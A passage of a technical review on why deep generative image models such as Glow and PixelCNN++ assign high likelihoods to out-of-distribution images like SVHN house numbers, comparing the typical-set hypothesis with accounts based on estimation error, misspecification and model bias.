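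$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $C$ makes the density integrate to one, if the integral is finite. A threshold on $p_\theta$ is then a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A threshold on the true density $p$ can only do as well or worse.

To find a real example, they needed a true density they could compute, so they treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They drew 40,000 samples from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs. The copy was clearly the worse model, scoring 3.67 BPD on fresh samples against 3.45 for the original. Yet thresholding the copy's likelihood detected out-of-distribution CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the original.

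The copy detected faces better because its errors gave them too little density, raising their BPD by more than they raised the BPD of the samples. To explain the house numbers, Zhang and colleagues need a model that gives them too much density. The experiment does show that a model can be further off on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones, but the copy was deliberately undertrained and they report no results for house numbers.

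Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat the same effect as an ordinary fact about detection, not as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. In their simplest example, the in-distribution data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the out-of-distribution data have mean 2 and the same variance. The true density gives an AUROC of about 0.855, because it also flags in-distribution points far to the left of zero. A model whose mean is moved far to the left fits the data badly, but it ranks points by how far right they are and reaches 0.921, the best possible value.

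They found the same conflict in real data. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a classifier's features of ImageNet images. Detection improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariances with cruder ones, although the fit to the in-distribution data got worse. Among RealNVP (RNVP) flows of several sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods did not reliably detect CIFAR-10 images better. Detection also failed when they scored images by the training loss of a diffusion transformer, a newer kind of generator.

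The conflict disappears if the two distributions have disjoint supports. A perfect model then gives every out-of-distribution image zero density, so Bishop's threshold makes no mistakes. Le Lan and Dinh had shown that a change of coordinates can rearrange densities almost arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues reply that the threshold still works in any coordinates, because an invertible map cannot move an out-of-distribution image into the support. Their argument holds for a perfect model but not for a trained flow, which gives every image some density.

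### Why leave out the most probable sequence?

A separate argument concerns the claim that detectors should use the typical set. Zhang and colleagues consider a long sequence of independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of being a one. The typical set contains sequences with close to 75% ones, so it excludes the all-ones sequence, even though that is the most probable sequence.

Suppose the all-ones sequence replaces one typical sequence, such as the one whose first 75% of flips are ones and the rest zeros. The new set has the same number of members and a slightly higher total probability. With 100 flips, the all-ones sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as the one it replaced. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify rejecting the all-ones sequence, since a set that includes it can be just as small and slightly more probable. The typical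 set is distinctive because its members are nearly equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see nothing in the purpose of detection that requires this.

The rule "accept any sequence with at least a certain number of ones" treats all orderings of the same flips alike, as the typical set does, and it accepts the all-ones sequence. This answers the possible objection that the swap singles out a sequence for no reason.

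A better defence would specify what kind of foreign source one expects. If the alternative is a coin that always lands on one, the all-ones sequence is about 3 trillion times as probable under the alternative as under the original coin, which is a strong reason to flag it. But if the alternative is a machine that flips the original coin 100 times and then sorts the results, the sequence with 75 ones followed by 25 zeros is about $2 \times 10^{23}$ times as probable under the alternative, and the typical set accepts that sequence. Excluding the dense core therefore makes sense against some foreign sources, but one can't tell which from the typical set. Li and colleagues similarly argue that although typicality matters more than density, different notions of typicality can give very different results, and the choice among them can be arbitrary.

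This argument does not refute the other half of the hypothesis. Images of house numbers could still have high density but negligible probability under the true distribution, whichever set a detector uses.

### A good generator with bad densities

The model's density on house numbers can be wrong without the error showing up in its samples or its test score, as Zhang and colleagues explain with a small example.

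Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million items, and the foreign distribution consists of 10,000 other items. A perfect model gives each genuine item a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each foreign item zero. Suppose another model moves 1% of the total probability from the genuine items to the foreign ones and spreads it evenly over them.

| Model | Each genuine item | Each foreign item | Average negative log-likelihood on genuine items |
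|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $1.00 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 | 13.8155 nats |
| After moving 1% | $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.00 \times 10^{-6}$ | 13.8255 nats |

Every foreign item is now more probable than any genuine one, because so few foreign items share the 1%. A likelihood threshold therefore ranks every pair wrongly, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The test score worsens by only 0.01 nats, and the model produces a foreign item about once in 100 draws.

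In general, if $|P|$ and $|Q|$ are the numbers of genuine and foreign items, the foreign ones become more probable once the moved share $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon > \frac{|Q|}{|P|+|Q|}$$

If there are only 100 foreign items, moving 0.01% of the probability to them is enough. The model then generates a foreign item once in 10,000 draws, and its test score is 13.8156.

The same calculation applies to the house numbers, which have a density advantage of about 3,300 bits under Glow. Suppose a model mistakenly gives them a total probability of $10^{-30}$. To have that advantage, they must occupy a region about $2^{3400}$ times smaller than the photographs do, which in 3,072 dimensions means a region about 2.15 times narrower in every direction. The mistake would lower the log-likelihood of each photograph by about $10^{-30}$ nats. No training set could reveal so small a difference,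 and maximum likelihood training would do practically nothing to correct the mistake.

Such a difference in volume is plausible, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check. Far more combinations of pixels give a textured picture than a smooth one. At the extreme, there are only about 17 million single-colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, one for each colour, out of $256^{3072}$ possible images.

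Supporters of the typical-set explanation apply the same arithmetic to the true distribution, to explain why CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers even if their density is high. Zhang and colleagues apply it only to the model. On both accounts, Glow would almost never generate a house number, so its samples can't show whether the true probability of one is extremely small or exactly zero.

### Are the supports disjoint?

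The case for estimation error assumes that the CIFAR-10 distribution excludes house numbers entirely, which Zhang and colleagues concede is "untestable". The assumption is also very strong, because even one house number with a probability of $10^{-100}$ would make the supports overlap. The people who selected CIFAR-10 from a huge collection of small pictures could conceivably have let one through by mistake.

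Details of the models complicate the claim further. A flow gives every image nonzero density, so Glow could not represent a distribution with limited support even with ideal training. The effect of the noise that modellers add to pixel values depends on the kind of noise. Uniform noise within one grey level keeps different stored images apart, so disjoint supports stay disjoint. Gaussian noise reaches every point in space, so a perfect model of images with Gaussian noise would give house numbers nonzero density.

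That density could still be negligible. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the closest photograph CIFAR-10 could contain differs from a given house number by 0.2 at every pixel value. The log density that this photograph contributes is then about 614,000 nats, or nearly 290 BPD, lower at the house number than at the photograph itself. Glow's 2.389 BPD would correspond to far too high a density, even though the supports overlap. So the objection that everything has full support defeats the formal version of the argument, but premise 5 requires the true density on house numbers to be high, and full support is no evidence for that.

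### Outliers that really are denser

To avoid the question of the true density of photographs, Wang and colleagues trained a VAE with a 64-dimensional latent code on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution. Its density can't be computed exactly, but they could calculate a lower bound. They then trained two other models, a PixelCNN++ and a large energy-based model, on 80,000 samples from the VAE.

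For outliers, they decoded hidden codes with half of the numbers set to zero. Zero is the most likely value of each number, so these images, like points near the centre of a Gaussian, should have higher density than ordinary samples but rarely be drawn. The VAE did give them higher densities, so a model that has learned the VAE's distribution correctly should do the same.

Both trained models assigned higher likelihoods to the outliers overall. But the likelihoods of outliers and ordinary samples overlapped much more under the energy-based model than under the VAE, so the energy-based model missed part of a real difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that determine what a model does where it has no data. They think these tendencies matter more than the data when the model is given foreign images, because 80,000 samples are very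 few in such a high-dimensional space.

In this experiment, the energy-based model was the one that departed from the true density. This weakens any argument that energy-based models have the right density, and Glow and PixelCNN++ the wrong one, because energy-based models sometimes give house numbers lower likelihoods than photographs. Wang and colleagues suspected that VAEs and autoregressive models make similar mistakes because of different biases. The researchers couldn't run the experiment in reverse, since the available methods for sampling from energy-based models rely on shortcuts such as stopping early.

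The experiment shows that atypical images can have a higher true density than typical ones and that a neural network can learn this. It is weaker evidence about house numbers, because the outliers came from the VAE's own decoder and so were in its support by design. The dispute is about whether CIFAR-10's support includes house numbers at all.

### Models that cannot fit the data

A model's density can be wrong for reasons other than too little data. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, argue that image models are probably misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters matches the true distribution. If so, high density on out-of-distribution images is to be expected.

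In their example, the data come from a mixture of two narrow one-dimensional Gaussians, centred at −1 and 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the model is a single Gaussian. Even with unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives the model a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, because it has to cover both groups. The model's density peaks at 0, where it is about 1.6 times as high as at −1 or 1. The true density at 0 is lower than at those points by a factor of more than $10^{21}$.

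The example is only partly comparable to the house numbers. The fitted Gaussian puts about 38% of its samples between −0.5 and 0.5, where there is practically no data, so the error is visible in its samples. Glow's samples do not contain house numbers. In high dimensions, however, a misspecified model can assign high density to images it does not generate. The Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels certainly does not match the distribution of photographs, and its densest point is the average image, a blur that neither the data nor the model's samples resemble.

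Song and colleagues also explain why ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Researchers choose models by their likelihood on held-out images from the training distribution. Since the entropy of that distribution is unknown, a good score cannot show how close the model is to it, and the test includes no out-of-distribution images.

Their own detector illustrates this. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network by their average and spread. The network computes these statistics from the current batch of images during training, but afterwards it normally uses fixed statistics from the training set. Song and colleagues scored batches of test images both ways with RealNVP, and the table gives the results in BPD.

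| RealNVP trained on | Images scored | Fixed statistics | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |

With the same weights, the model gives house numbers either a far higher or a far lower likelihood than photographs, while its score on photographs barely changes. The two columns can't be compared as densities for a single image, because with batch statistics each image's score depends on the others in its batch. Even so, the table shows that a good fit to CIFAR-10 does little to constrain the likelihoods a network assigns to house numbers.

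### Training the density down

If the high likelihoods are a mistake, it should be possible to remove them without harming the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST clothing and lower the likelihood of MNIST digits, down to a set floor. With ordinary training, the one-sided AUROC on digits was 0.097. With the added penalty it was 1.000, averaged over five training runs. The log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, a loss of about 0.02 BPD, which is slightly more than the variation between runs. They cite an earlier experiment that did the same with flows.

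So the architecture can represent a density that fits clothing almost as well and is low on digits, but ordinary training does not find it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of architecture and maximum likelihood training. Part of the problem may be that maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving low density to real data but only indirectly for placing density elsewhere, so it favours models that spread density too widely.

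The experiment does not show that the low density on digits is correct, because the penalty would have pushed it down whatever the true density was. The small change in the score on clothing does not favour either side. If digits really had high density but a total probability of $10^{-30}$, removing them from the model would change the score by only about $10^{-30}$ nats per garment. The result does show that a good score on clothing leaves the density on digits almost completely undetermined, so we cannot infer that a density is accurate on digits from its accuracy on clothing. This is enough to undermine premise 5.

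In experiments with flow models, training on CIFAR-10 while lowering the model's likelihood on CelebA faces fixed the problem for faces, but images of house numbers still got likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10 images. Using this method therefore requires knowing in advance which kinds of out-of-distribution images will appear.

### Do the models disagree?

If many models fit the training data equally well, they may differ on foreign images, and their disagreement could itself reveal which images are foreign. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this by sampling many plausible settings of a VAE's weights instead of keeping a single best one. They then measured how evenly an image's likelihood was spread over the resulting models:

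$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{p_m(x)}{\sum_k p_k(x)}$$

If all $M$ models give the image the same likelihood, $D$ equals $M$. If one model gives it a far higher likelihood than the rest, $D$ is close to 1, and the detector flags the image.

In the version that also sampled the encoder's weights, the AUROC was 0.921 for digits under VAEs trained on clothing, compared with 0.557 for the plain likelihood and 0.482 for the typicality test. For CIFAR-10 images under VAEs trained on SVHN, the three AUROCs were 0.814, 0.574 and 0.395. The likelihood was a poor detector in this direction and a decent one in the opposite direction, unlike in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments. Disagreement was less informative when two classes of clothing were held out as foreign, with an AUROC of 0.683.

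The models' disagreement supports estimation error in the cases tested, because perfect models would agree. The results do not include disagreement scores for SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model, and most of the evidence for that pair is against estimation error. Averaging five Glow models left SVHN's likelihood advantage almost unchanged, and flows, PixelCNNs, the VAEs of two other groups and even a plain Gaussian all assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. This agreement could mean that the models are right or that they share a bias.

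### Which way the errors go

Estimation error accounts for the different results that Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE gave on the same letters, which the typical set hypothesis leaves unexplained. It also does not require house numbers to belong to the CIFAR-10 distribution. But estimation error alone does not predict which out-of-distribution images get high likelihoods. If CIFAR-10's support excludes both house numbers and static, any density Glow gives to either is an error. Glow still gives house numbers a far higher density than static, and explaining that difference requires a theory of the models' biases.

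In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) attribute the failure to a combination of model bias and a domain prior, which is roughly what natural images have in common whatever they show. Zhang and colleagues report that when Schirrmeister's group replaced the convolutional layers of a Glow model with fully connected ones, detection improved on the problematic pairs of data sets, although the likelihoods got worse. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole picture, so it may learn local regularities that house numbers share with photographs.

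Convolutions cannot be the whole cause, because the plain Gaussian has none and still assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The Gaussian does capture the similarity between neighbouring pixels, so the error account is close to the entropy and complexity accounts, which also attribute the high likelihoods to smooth, predictable images. The remaining dispute is whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also assign higher likelihoods to smooth images of house numbers.

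The typical set hypothesis more easily explains why the models agree on SVHN, since accurate models will agree. But the only evidence that the true density is high on house numbers comes from these same models. Wang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about whether real out-of-distribution images should have higher likelihoods.

A more decisive experiment would be to train models on samples from a known distribution that definitely excludes some simple foreign images, then check whether the models give those images high densities anyway. Neither experiment with a known true distribution took this form. In one, the outliers came from the true distribution's own decoder. In the other, the true distribution was a Glow, which gives every image some density.
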